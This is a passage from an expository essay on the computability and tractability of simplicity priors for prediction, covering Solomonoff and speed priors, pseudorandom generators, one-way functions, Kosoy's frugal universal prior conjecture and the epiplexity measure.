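| Original mixture | Kept, so the probabilities of the next bit can add up to less than 1 | Yes |
| Normalised mixture | Kept, but the probabilities of the next bit are rescaled to add up to 1 | Yes |
| Measure mixture | Left out | No, for at least some universal machines |

Leaving these programs out requires knowing which programs print forever. Running a program can't always show this, because it may print again after a year of silence or stop for good after a million symbols. The normalised mixture avoids this problem without increasing regret, because it never gives a string less probability than the original mixture.

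Planning with a simplicity prior is even harder to compute than prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not limit computable, although an agent whose policy is within a small margin of optimal can be. Exact ties are one obstacle, because a running estimate of the best action can switch forever between two equally good ones.

Putnam's argument shows that a learner loses the universal guarantee if it stops the calculation on a computable schedule, even when the predictions are limit computable.

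### Fast hypotheses, but too many of them

Limiting the programs' length and running time makes the predictions computable and preserves the regret bound, but running every program within those limits is still far too slow.

That this method is slow doesn't prove that no quicker one exists, but complexity theory provides evidence against one. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution, such as whether a timetable without clashes exists. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

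Prediction can be NP-hard even when every hypothesis is fast. For example, suppose a puzzle has 100 yes-or-no choices and a list of rules. The learner has one hypothesis for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of choices, and each of these hypotheses has weight 2⁻¹⁰¹. It prints 1, 1 if its combination obeys all the rules, and 0, 0 otherwise. One other hypothesis, with the much smaller weight 2⁻²⁰⁰, prints 1, 0.

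Suppose the first bit is 1. The surviving hypotheses are the puzzle's solutions, if there are any, and the extra hypothesis. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then almost exactly 1 if the puzzle has a solution and 0 if it doesn't. Anyone who could estimate this probability, even roughly, could therefore determine whether the puzzle has a solution, which is NP-hard when the rules can be chosen freely.

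The full time-bounded Solomonoff prior contains many other programs that fit the data, so the example does not prove that prediction is hard under that prior, but Kosoy states that Bayesian inference with it is also NP-hard. A tighter time limit would not make the puzzle easier, because the difficulty comes from the number of combinations, and each program takes very few steps to check its one combination against the rules.

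However, NP-hardness alone does not rule out a fast learner with low regret. It concerns exact prediction on worst-case strings, and in the puzzle a learner that tosses a coin for both bits loses only two bits. Ruling out the regret bound for fast learners would require sequences on which every one of them keeps losing bits.

### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

Pseudorandom generators produce such sequences. A generator is a fast program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. Under the standard definition, given in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), any polynomial-time yes-or-no test must answer yes with nearly the same probability on a generated string as on true coin flips. The two probabilities may differ by at most ε(k), which shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator meets this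 definition exactly when no polynomial-time algorithm can guess the next bit of its output noticeably better than chance.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist, though modern cryptography depends on them. They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Finzi and colleagues describe how the generator in JAX, a numerical computing library, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

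Suppose a generator with a 2,000-bit program turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. A Bayesian learner that knows the generator but not the seed starts with 2¹²⁸ equally weighted hypotheses, one for each seed. Each observed bit rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so the learner loses about one bit per step for roughly the first 128 steps and then predicts the rest almost perfectly. A learner with a time-bounded Solomonoff prior also has to discover the generator, so the true hypothesis is about 2,128 bits long and the total loss is at most about that many bits.

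No fast predictor can come close to this. A predictor that loses L bits on an n-bit string could compress it by n − L bits. Because the predictor's probabilities for all n-bit strings add up to 1, it can save t bits or more on at most one in 2ᵗ strings of true coin flips. If a fast predictor saved ten bits or more on generated strings much more often than one time in 1,024, checking for that saving would quickly distinguish generated strings from random ones, which the definition rules out.

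The chance of saving at least t bits on a generated string is therefore at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε(k). Adding up these chances for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives an average saving of at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 bits, plus nε(k). This yields the bound that Finzi and colleagues prove for any polynomial-time model:

expected loss on n generated bits > n − 2 − nε(k)

If ε is one in a billion, the expected loss on a million bits is above 999,997 bits.

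| Predictor | Loss on the million bits | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the generator and the seed | 0 | Fast |
| Exact Bayesian, knows the generator | About 128 | Search over 2¹²⁸ seeds, by the obvious method |
| Exact Bayesian, time-bounded Solomonoff prior | At most about 2,128 | Search over an even larger set of programs |
| Any polynomial-time predictor | More than 999,997 on average | Polynomial |
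| Coin-tossing | 1,000,000 | Almost none |

A regret of 2,128 bits over a million observations is about 0.002 bits per step, so the bound is statistically feasible. But a machine that tested a billion billion seeds per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A fast learner can do no better than treat the sequence as coin flips, which gives a regret of nearly one bit at every step.

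The theorem concerns the average over seeds, because a fast predictor with one particular seed built in would predict that seed's sequence perfectly. It applies to a family of generators with ever longer seeds, for example one that stretches k bits to k³ bits. If the seed always has 128 bits, then 2¹²⁸ is a constant, and trying every seed formally takes polynomial time. The figures for 128 bits therefore also depend on the belief that a good generator is already secure at that length.

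A fixed polynomial limit on the programs' running time does not remove the problem, because pseudorandom generators are fast enough to fit within any limit that allows ordinary programs. Kosoy lists short programs with a fixed polynomial time limit among the classes for which feasible learning algorithms can be ruled out. Giving the learner somewhat more time than its hypotheses doesn't help either, since a generator's output is by definition unpredictable even with any polynomial amount of extra time.

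### Charging programs for their running time

A prior can give less weight to slower programs instead of imposing a sharp cut-off. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objected that Solomonoff's prior assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative rests on the postulate, as stated in *The New AI*, that the total probability of everything that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t.

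The prior is based on an algorithm called FAST. In phase i, FAST runs every program of up to i bits, giving each program of ℓ bits 2^(i − ℓ) steps. In phase 30, for example, a 10-bit program gets about a million steps and a 30-bit program gets one. Strings that appear in early phases get high probability. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* shows that, as a sequence grows, only continuations with fast programs are probable under this prior.

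*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−2ℓ)/t, where t is the time it takes to print the sequence so far. The paper proposes a variant with weight 2^(−ℓ)/t, in which doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit of length. The two priors can rank programs differently. In the table, program A has 100 bits and takes 2⁴⁰ steps (about a trillion), while program B has 120 bits and takes 2¹⁰ steps (about a thousand).

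| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | More probable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹²⁰ | A, by a factor of about a million |
| Schmidhuber | 2⁻²⁴⁰ | 2⁻²⁵⁰ | A, by a factor of about a thousand |
| Filan, Hutter and Leike | 2⁻¹⁴⁰ | 2⁻¹³⁰ | B, by a factor of about a thousand |

Both speed priors predict well on a fixed sequence that some program can compute in polynomial time. Suppose a 2,000-bit program prints the first n bits of the sequence in n² steps. Printing a million bits then takes about 2⁴⁰ steps, so the log loss is at most about 2,040 bits under the variant, 4,040 under Schmidhuber's prior, and 2,000 under Solomonoff's. The extra loss for running time grows only logarithmically with n, as does the number of wrong guesses.

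When chance is involved, Filan and colleagues prove a bound only for their variant. It requires that a polynomial-time program can calculate the true probabilities to within a constant factor. If each step's loss lies between 0 and 1 and a predictor that knows the truth has expected loss L, then

extra expected loss ≤ 2D + 2√(L·D)

where D grows like log n. If D were 100 and L were 250,000 over a million steps, the extra loss would be at most 10,200, or about 1 per cent of the steps. For Schmidhuber's prior the same proof fails. A program that prints a particular run of coin flips has to contain the flips, and his prior charges double for every bit of program, so the resulting bound on regret grows as fast as the number of flips. Filan and colleagues suspect that no good bound exists but leave the question open.

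Filan and colleagues use a scaled-down version of Putnam's argument to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior to within a small constant factor. If such an algorithm existed, the sequence constructed to defeat it would also be computable in polynomial time. The predictor would then be wrong at every step of that sequence, but the loss bound allows only logarithmically many errors on it. Unlike the pseudorandom example, this proof relies on no unproved cryptographic assumption.

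The known algorithms take far longer than polynomial time. For Schmidhuber's prior, the running time is exponential. Ignoring smaller factors, the upper bound for a 20-bit string is about 2⁴⁰ steps. For the variant, the running time is doubly exponential, and the bound for a 20-bit string is a number with more than 300,000 digits.

Predicting from Schmidhuber's prior takes polynomial time on any sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time, whereas predicting from the variant takes exponential time. In the proof, however, the polynomial is multiplied by 2^(2ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the program that prints the sequence. This factor is constant for any one sequence, so the bound is still polynomial. The polynomial bound covers the pseudorandom sequence, which is easy to compute once the seed is known, but the seed's 128 bits alone make the factor 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

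Speed priors penalise programs that run slowly, but the program with the right seed runs quickly. Finding that program is slow, because it is one of 2¹²⁸ programs that run equally quickly.

Limiting the number of candidate programs can make prediction feasible. Filan and colleagues describe a polynomial-time predictor that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. It learns any process whose probabilities a program can compute within a fixed polynomial time limit, provided the number of program bits needed for the first n observations grows only logarithmically with n. For a million observations, log₂ n is about 20, and there are about a million 20-bit programs. Allowing 40 bits raises the number to about a trillion. Filan and colleagues point out that someone has to fix both limits in advance, and that the predictor can miss regularities that need slightly more time.

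### Small classes that a computer can learn

Other tractable priors replace general programs with a simpler class, such as Markov processes, in which the probabilities for the next observation depend only on the current state. For example, if the state is the last ten bits, there are 1,024 states, and the learner can keep a separate count of zeros and ones for each. Every new bit then requires only one lookup and one update.

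The regret is also small. Over 1,000 tosses of a coin, a learner with the Jeffreys prior lost at most 5.8 bits more than the best-fitting coin. With a million observations, each of the 1,024 counters records about 1,000 bits on average, so the total regret against the best process of this kind is at most about 6,000 bits, or 0.006 bits per step.

Such a learner misses simple patterns that reach further back than its memory. Suppose a sequence starts with 100 coin flips, and each later bit copies the one 100 places earlier, with a 10% chance of being flipped. A short program that contains this rule loses about 0.47 bits per step. The last ten bits carry no information about the next one, so the Markov learner loses a full bit per step however much data it sees. Extending its memory to 100 bits would require 2¹⁰⁰ counters.

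*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions somewhat richer tractable classes for agents that act, including decision processes in which a short list of numerical features describes each state. Kosoy criticizes all of these classes because they exclude traps, usually contain no preference for simple hypotheses, and cannot express sophisticated models of the real world.

### The frugal universal prior

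Kosoy's frugal universal prior would have to avoid the faults of both groups. It would have to favour simple hypotheses, cover rich ones, and make planning feasible when the true hypothesis is known and learning feasible when it is not. She thinks the learning requirement is probably strictly stronger than the planning requirement, and the pseudorandom example shows how planning can be feasible when learning is not. An agent that is told the generator and the seed predicts every bit quickly, so each such hypothesis meets the planning requirement, but the learning requirement fails when the agent has to learn the seed from the data.

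For pure prediction, the priors compare as follows.

| Prior | Preference for simplicity | Range of models | Prediction in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | Yes | All computable processes | No, uncomputable |
| Time-bounded Solomonoff | Yes | All programs within the limits | No, if pseudorandom generators exist |
| Speed priors | Yes, combined with speed | All programs, with slow ones penalised | No |
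| Vovk's predictor | Admits only very short programs | Narrow | Yes |
| Markov, ten-bit memory | None | Very narrow | Yes |

Kosoy suspects that time limits work badly because they are unrelated to how a hypothesis is put together. She would prefer a new language for hypotheses that builds large models out of small parts and can express only models that are feasible to work with. For instance, if the 100 objects in the earlier example don't affect one another, a learner can keep a ten-by-ten table of transition probabilities for each object, or 10,000 numbers in all.

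One of her candidate languages has two operations, one that combines parts that do not interact and one that stacks processes that run on different timescales. An algorithm can find the optimal policy for any model in this language in time polynomial in the length of the model's description. That meets the planning requirement, but no one has yet proved regret bounds for learning such models. Many objects in the real world also do interact, and a language that handles interactions freely enough to express a pseudorandom generator with its seed has the original problem again, at least when the reference predictor knows the seed.

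Decision processes with few states are feasible to learn but too limited, and short programs with a polynomial time limit are rich but infeasible. She argues that some class in between should be small enough to learn and rich enough to be useful. This argument is weak on its own, because every useful class might be infeasible. She also points to deep learning, in which relatively simple algorithms that are not designed for one domain solve a wide variety of problems. The existence of a suitable class seems to her the simplest explanation for this.

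In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she goes further and finds it plausible that deep-learning systems such as transformers already learn with the frugal universal prior. If so, a theory of deep learning might reveal what the prior is. She does not prioritize this route, partly because many academics already work on it and partly because a breakthrough could also make AI systems more capable.

The success of deep learning is good evidence that some processes much richer than a small Markov process can be predicted in practice. Finzi and colleagues note that neural networks compress many kinds of data well, which means they achieve low log loss on them. Much of the structure in text, images and sound must therefore be learnable with feasible computation.

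These successes are much weaker evidence for a prior that meets all of Kosoy's requirements. A regret bound covers every hypothesis in a class, whereas the successes concern the data that people happened to collect, which may come from unusually easy members of a class that is hard as a whole. The true process behind such data probably lies outside any feasible class. The successes could also come from several different classes, each suited to some kinds of data, with no single prior that accounts for them all.

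Listing what a neural network can represent does not identify the class either. A moderately large network can carry out any fast computation, including running a pseudorandom generator with a particular seed built in. If pseudorandom generators exist, no polynomial-time training method can find that network's weights from the generator's output. Training can therefore find only some of the functions that networks can represent, and Kosoy acknowledges that she has only speculations about which ones.

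## Could a time-bounded Solomonoff prior still meet a feasible bound?

Kosoy used to think that no straightforward time-bounded version of the Solomonoff prior could be the frugal universal prior, because exact inference with such a prior is NP-hard. She later proposed what she called a bold conjecture, that a polynomial-time learner might still achieve an effective epistemic regret bound for it. The learner would only have to keep its regret below a bound that allows for whatever takes too long to compute, without having to compute the mixture itself.

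Pseudorandom generators are one reason inference is hard, and Kosoy finds it plausible that they are in some sense the only reason. To predict a generator's output, a learner has to find the seed, which has no more structure than the password in the password game. A fair bound for that game has to allow for a search that doubles in length with each extra bit of the password. If a bound made the same allowance for seeds, perhaps a fast learner could meet it.

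Suppose a learner knows the generator but not its 20-bit seed. An exact Bayesian learner compares all 1,048,576 seeds with the data and loses about 20 bits in total. A learner with less compute stores the first 60 bits, then tests one seed per step against them, giving every bit a probability of 1/2 until it finds the seed. The search takes about 524,000 steps on average, so the learner loses about 524,000 bits, after which its regret stops growing. If it tests 1,000 seeds per step, it loses only about 580 bits. An agent at a password prompt can't speed up its search this way because it gets only one guess per step.

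Kosoy gives no formula for the bound. One form that fits her description is

regret ≤ poly(s) · 2^(k − s)

where k is the time-bounded complexity of the true hypothesis, s is its time-bounded sophistication, and poly(s) is some fixed power of s. The difference k − s is then the number of arbitrary bits. For a 2,000-bit generator with a 128-bit seed, the second factor is 2¹²⁸, so the bound promises nothing over any realistic run. That is as it should be, because no fast learner can predict such a sequence.

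A much weaker bound, with 2^k in place of both factors, is easy to meet. The learner adds one program to a mixture at each step, so it reaches any k-bit program after roughly 2^k steps. The conjecture is interesting only because it would make the structural part of a hypothesis easy to learn.

### A fixed seed and a random seed

Kosoy considers two possible counterexamples. In one, the true hypothesis is a generator with a particular seed built in. The seed adds to the hypothesis's time-bounded complexity, because a fast program for the sequence has to contain it, but not to its time-bounded sophistication, because the seed is arbitrary. The bound therefore includes a penalty exponential in the seed's length, which is large enough to allow for a search for the seed.

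Grouping hypotheses by their sophisticated core would not be enough here. The reference predictor for the group would have the generator built in and would average over the seeds. On the million-bit sequence from the previous section, it would lose about 128 bits, while any fast learner would lose nearly a million bits on average. The exponential penalty has to be large enough to make up the difference.

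In the other case, the true hypothesis draws a seed at random and prints the generator's output. Its program is short and fast and contains no seed, so there are no arbitrary bits to count, but prediction is just as hard. Kosoy's answer depends on whether "time-bounded" means that a hypothesis must make its predictions within the time limit. If it does, this program doesn't qualify, because it can produce a sequence quickly but can't quickly predict the next bit from the earlier ones. Any program that can make these predictions in time must be longer than every polynomial in the seed's length, so k itself makes the bound very large.

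| True hypothesis | Source of the difficulty | Term meant to absorb it |
|---|---|---|
| Generator with a fixed seed | The program contains arbitrary bits that are hard to find | The factor 2^(k − s) |
| Generator with a random seed | No short program predicts the next bit quickly | The complexity k, if hypotheses must predict quickly |

The second answer requires generators that are secure even against predictors with useful information built in, because a moderately long program might contain data that help it predict. Finzi and colleagues' definition covers this case, since it allows the fast test an extra input string of any polynomial length.

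The measure in Kosoy's note on the intelligence of policies adds the logarithm of running time to program length, so it could treat the two cases more evenly. Kosoy also builds a bounded prior from it, in which each environment's weight is 2 to the minus its value on this measure. If doubling the running time counts as much as adding one bit of program, a predictor that searches through 2¹²⁸ seeds scores about 128 bits higher than the generator alone, and so does a predictor with the seed built in.

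### One-way functions

The claim that pseudorandomness is the only obstacle rests on results about one-way functions. A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute it but, given f(x) for a random x, any polynomial-time algorithm has a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to the same value. Multiplication is a candidate, because a computer can multiply two 500-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no known algorithm for ordinary computers can recover the primes from the product in a realistic time.

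Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist. Every pseudorandom generator is itself a one-way function from seeds to outputs. An algorithm that recovered the seeds could tell generated strings from random ones, since almost no random string has a seed that produces it. Cryptographers have also shown how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function, although this direction is much harder.

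Liu and Pass (2023), in *On One-way Functions and the Worst-case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, call the existence of one-way functions arguably the most important problem in cryptography. Many candidates are known, but none has been proven one-way. A proof would show that some NP problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, because checking whether an input produces a given output takes only one evaluation of the function.

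Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity provides the connection with simplicity priors. For a string x, Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is "mildly hard" to compute on average. This means that, for some polynomial p, no fast algorithm computes Kᵗ correctly on more than a fraction 1 − 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. The time limit t can be any polynomial in n at least slightly larger than n.

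One direction of the proof uses a function that takes a number ℓ and an ℓ-bit program, and returns ℓ and whatever the program prints within t steps. This function is easy to compute, so if one-way functions do not exist, some fast algorithm inverts it on most inputs. We can then find Kᵗ(x) by using that algorithm to search for a program of length 1 that prints x, then length 2, and so on until it finds one.

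For the other direction, suppose a fast algorithm computes Kᵗ. A million-bit string from the generator with the 128-bit seed has a Kᵗ of at most about 2,128, while a typical random string of the same length has a Kᵗ of about a million, so the algorithm could tell them apart. However, generated strings are so rare that an algorithm could be wrong on all of them and still be right on almost all strings. Liu and Pass avoid this problem with a generator that stretches its seed only slightly, so that its outputs make up a larger share of all strings.

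Similar equivalences hold in other settings. Liu and Pass (2023), in *One-way Functions and Hardness of (Probabilistic) Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, replace the uniform distribution over strings with any distribution that a fast program can sample, for a version of Kᵗ in which programs share a public random string. According to *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024), Ilango, Ren and Santhanam proved that one-way functions exist if and only if Kolmogorov complexity without a time limit is hard to approximate well on average for some samplable distribution.

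### Prediction without one-way functions

Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin suggested in 1990 that universal inductive inference is feasible exactly when one-way functions do not exist. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) report that the 1990 paper gave neither an exact statement nor a proof, and that few people understood its ideas.

Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) supplied both for the average case. In their setting, a constant-size program randomly generates a second program, which generates the sequence. If there are no one-way functions, a polynomial-time algorithm predicts well for most programs drawn this way.

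The algorithm may take much longer for some programs, because its running time is exponential in the program's computational depth. This depth is roughly the length of the program's shortest description that runs quickly minus the length of its shortest description with no time limit. A 128-bit seed chosen by coin flips needs about 128 bits with or without a time limit, so its depth is close to zero. A seed that a short program can find only after a very long search has a short description, but not one that runs quickly, so its depth could be almost 128 bits.

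This result is proved and includes an exponential penalty, but the penalty is for something different from what Kosoy has in mind. A random seed adds almost no penalty here, because without one-way functions a fast algorithm can usually recover it. The penalty is large for seeds with a hidden regularity that takes a very long time to compute.

### A predictor for every fast environment

The 2025 paper removes the restriction to most programs but makes a stronger assumption. Hirahara and Nanashima assume that a fast randomised algorithm can estimate the complexity of every string x. The estimate must lie between K(x), the complexity without a time limit, and Kᵗ(x) plus a term that grows logarithmically with the length of x.

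This assumption would hold if NP problems were easy on average. The assumption is equivalent to the existence of a fast average-case algorithm for Kᵗ that sometimes returns no answer but does not return wrong ones. The 2023 result needs only an algorithm that is usually right, even if it does not flag its errors. It is an open question whether the existence of one kind of algorithm guarantees the existence of the other.

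In the theorem, an unknown program of s bits uses random coin flips to generate a sequence of n-bit symbols within t steps. The learner receives s, n, t and two error limits, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's distribution for the next symbol in a randomly chosen round is within ε of the true one in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

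The table shows how many rounds this takes for a 2,128-bit program that generates single bits, with ε and δ both equal to 0.1. The figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Running time | Rounds needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully polynomial version | Polynomial in t | s·n²/(ε⁶δ⁵) | 200 trillion |
| Version that knows the number of rounds in advance | t to a power proportional to 1/δ | s/(ε²δ) | 2.1 million |
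| Lower limit for any learner, however slow | Unlimited | s/ε² + s/δ | 230,000 |

The algorithm imitates a Bayesian learner with a time-bounded universal prior. A universal machine runs a random program for t steps, and the learner predicts how the output continues, given that the output begins with the observed data. The simplest method is to draw programs until one prints output that begins with that data. This takes about a million attempts for a 20-bit history, but about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for a 1,000-bit one.

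To avoid this, Hirahara and Nanashima divide the data into blocks. The random programs can read the earlier blocks as advice, so their output has to match only the current block. For longer blocks, the algorithm replaces repeated drawing with a method for inverting functions, which the assumption provides. This takes time exponential in the block's computational depth given the earlier blocks.

The proof therefore has to show that most blocks are shallow. Its main lemma, a chain rule, bounds the sum of the blocks' depths by the depth of the whole sequence plus a term of order log t for each block. A fast s-bit program is very unlikely to produce a sequence much deeper than s. With at least s/log t blocks, the average depth is of order log t, and time exponential in log t is polynomial in t. Earlier proof methods gave an error that grew with the square of the number of blocks, which would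 have been too large.

A few blocks can still be deep. The version in the table's second row takes longer to handle all but a fraction δ of them. The fully polynomial version joins neighbouring blocks that the algorithm predicts well, then repeats the process on the merged blocks. Each repetition at least halves the number of blocks, so about log(1/δ) repetitions are enough.

An exact Bayesian learner's total regret would stay below about s bits however long the sequence. The efficient algorithm has no such guarantee, because its analysis allows extra regret of order log t in every block and guarantees nothing in a fraction δ of the rounds. Its average regret per step can still go to zero, since a learner with more rounds can choose smaller ε and δ.

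The first version of the paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025), also applied the method to decisions that do not affect the data and whose loss lies between 0 and γ. If NP is easy on average, then after about sγ²/(ε²δ) rounds the learner's choice has an expected loss within ε of the minimum in all but a fraction δ of the rounds.

### Does this support the conjecture?

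Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist. If they are right, the 2025 theorem's assumption is false. The average-case theorem is still informative in that case, because it shows that prediction can be hard on average only if generators exist. Kosoy relies on this step, but it does not show that every hard environment consists of an easily learned structure and a short hidden seed.

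The earlier example with the 20-bit seed was manageable because the learner already knew the generator. Suppose it has to find both a 2,000-bit generator and a 128-bit seed. If the generator counts as structure, the bound allows a penalty of 2¹²⁸ for the seed but only a power of 2,000 for the generator. The sequence passes every fast test for randomness, so the learner can't tell it has the right generator until it also tries the right seed. Trying every combination could take up to 2²¹²⁸ attempts. For any one generator this is a constant, but a useful bound would have to hold for all generators with the same constants.

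A learner might do better if it had already encountered the generator in a simpler setting, for instance with a visible seed, but Kosoy's conjecture, as stated, does not require this. One could also avoid the problem by counting the generator's own code as arbitrary information. Whether that works depends on the definition of time-bounded sophistication, which Kosoy leaves open ("whatever the latter means").

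The interpreter with a clock makes ordinary sophistication unstable, and it causes a similar problem here. If the structural program may run for polynomially longer than the program it replaces, the interpreter can be the structure of every hypothesis. The generator and the seed then both count as arbitrary input, so the penalty is about 2²¹²⁸ and the program-by-program search meets the bound. If a tighter time limit excludes the interpreter, the generator counts as structure and the learner has to find it efficiently. The conjecture is trivial under the first definition and looks very hard to satisfy under the second, so a useful definition would have to lie between them.

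Kosoy concedes that the evidence is "a lot weaker" because the results are average-case. A regret bound has to hold for every hypothesis, including rare ones with great computational depth, which an average-case theorem need not cover. The 2025 theorem covers every fast environment, but it relies on a stronger assumption, so the existence of an environment where prediction is hard would not necessarily imply that one-way functions exist.

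Researchers are still working on that gap. In a 2026 conference paper, *One-Way Functions and Boundary Hardness of Randomized Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass revisit whether the worst-case hardness of telling structured strings from random ones implies that one-way functions exist. A positive answer would strengthen Kosoy's first step considerably, since any such hardness would then imply that pseudorandom generators exist.

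Another theorem in the 2025 paper needs no unproved assumption. Hirahara and Nanashima cut a sequence of bits into blocks and describe each block with a short, fast program that can read the earlier blocks. A polynomial-time algorithm can predict the sequence to any fixed accuracy if and only if the average total length of these descriptions is close to the entropy of the source. A single family of algorithms, indexed by the accuracy and a running-time exponent, can predict every source that any efficient algorithm can.

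This result holds whether or not one-way functions exist, and it handles the random seed correctly. The million-bit source has 128 bits of entropy, but fast block-by-block descriptions need nearly a million bits, so the theorem does not guarantee that a fast learner can predict it. However, the theorem applies only to sufficiently long sequences and does not specify how the required length depends on the complexity of the hypothesis. Hirahara and Nanashima also warn that a large hidden constant may make their algorithm too slow to use.

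### Epiplexity as a candidate definition

In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. They call it epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It starts from a source X, which is a probability distribution over n-bit strings, and a time limit T. Among all programs P that can both draw samples and calculate probabilities within T steps, one finds the program that minimises

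length of P + expected log loss of P on X

The epiplexity of X is the length of the best program, or of the shorter one if two programs tie. That program's expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part of the data that looks random to a learner with the same time bound.

Part of the motivation was that ordinary sophistication is hard to determine for specific examples. Gregory Chaitin proved that any given formal system has a limit L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has Kolmogorov complexity greater than L. The same limit applies to sophistication, up to a constant. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas large AI models contain terabytes of information.

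The next table applies the definition to million-bit sources. The first two rows follow from results in the paper, with the generator's advantage set to one in a billion. The third row is calculated from the definition for a typical seed.

| Source | Epiplexity (bits) | Time-bounded entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | A small constant | 1,000,000 |
| Generator with a random seed | A small constant | More than 999,997 |
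| Generator with one fixed seed | About 2,100 | Close to 0 |

Epiplexity handles the random seed well. It requires a program to calculate probabilities quickly, so coin-tossing serves as the model instead of the generator. Kosoy's second case needs this kind of requirement.

The fixed seed is a problem because epiplexity counts nearly all of its bits as structure, while Kosoy needs them to count as arbitrary. A fast program that contains the generator and the seed is about 2,128 bits long and has no loss, while a fast program without the seed has a loss of nearly a million bits, so the best program contains nearly all of the seed. Ordinary sophistication can separate the generator from the seed because it only requires a program that turns the seed into the data. Epiplexity requires probabilities, and calculating those without the seed would mean searching for it.

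Epiplexity does give a statistical regret bound, by the dominance argument. A learner can mix all the programs that run within the time limit, giving each ℓ-bit program weight 2^(−ℓ). Its regret against the best program is then at most the epiplexity of the source. With a random seed, the bound is a small constant, and a learner that tosses coins meets it immediately. With a fixed seed, the bound is about 2,100 bits, but a fast learner still can't find the seed. The definition gives no way to tell which of those bits should carry an exponential penalty.

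Finzi and colleagues' methods for estimating epiplexity also involve regret. One method trains a neural network on a stream of data and records its loss on each token (in text, a word or part of a word) before the network learns from that token. The estimate is the total loss in excess of the network's final loss, which is the network's regret relative to its own final state. For example, if the loss averages 4.5 bits per token over a billion tokens and the final loss is 4 bits per token, the estimate is 500 million bits.

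The other method is more rigorous but takes more computation. A trained "teacher" network generates data for a "student" network. One can then describe the student in about as many bits as its expected regret against the teacher, which is the sum of the divergences between the teacher's predictions and the student's at each step. Low regret therefore guarantees a short description of the student. The paper does not prove that a short structural description allows a fast learner to achieve low regret, which is the direction Kosoy's conjecture needs.

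Finzi and colleagues measure computing time in arithmetic operations, counting about six per parameter for each training token, so a network with 100 million parameters trained on a billion tokens uses about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. For each amount of computing time, they look for the network size and amount of training data that give the shortest total description. Across four groups of datasets, the first method usually gave larger estimates than the second, but the two sets of estimates were well correlated.

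In these experiments, the structural part of a typical dataset was orders of magnitude smaller than the random part. Epiplexity also correlated with how well networks performed on data unlike their training data. Reordering the same data could increase the measured structure and improve performance on new tasks, even when the training loss got worse. The researchers caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

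Proofs so far guarantee only small amounts of such structure. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist that are secure even against programs with built-in advice, then some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n. For a million-bit source, this is about 20 bits, up to an unknown constant factor. The proof is a counting argument and does not identify any of these sources. In some natural data, measured structure grows much faster, as a power of the dataset's size.

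## What happens when no hypothesis in the prior is true?

The classical regret bound assumes realizability, meaning that the true process is one of the learner's hypotheses. This condition is hard to meet for a learner that has to predict quickly, because its hypotheses must be quick to compute and the real world probably isn't. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that the physical world is computationally far more complex than the agent.

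The agent's own behaviour raises the same difficulty. As Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each hypothesis must take less computation than the agent itself. This means that no hypothesis can contain an exact model of the agent. A paradox also arises because an agent that is given a prediction of its next action might do the opposite.

The forum post *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows that a learner can keep making bad predictions indefinitely when none of its hypotheses is true. The learner assumes a coin with a fixed unknown bias and starts from the uniform prior, but the actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 15 tosses, ten of them tails, the learner gives tails a probability of 11/17, or about 65 per cent, and then sees 16 heads in a row. At the end of each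 later run, the learner's probability for the side that has just come up is close to 2/3, so it favours the wrong side for about the first third of the next run.

In the long run, this learner loses between 0.92 and 1 bit per toss on average, on a sequence that a short program predicts perfectly. Its regret against the best-fitting coin is still at most about 20 bits over a million tosses. The bound against each hypothesis holds, but it doesn't ensure good predictions here because no fixed coin predicts the sequence well.

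### Does a learner have to simulate the world?

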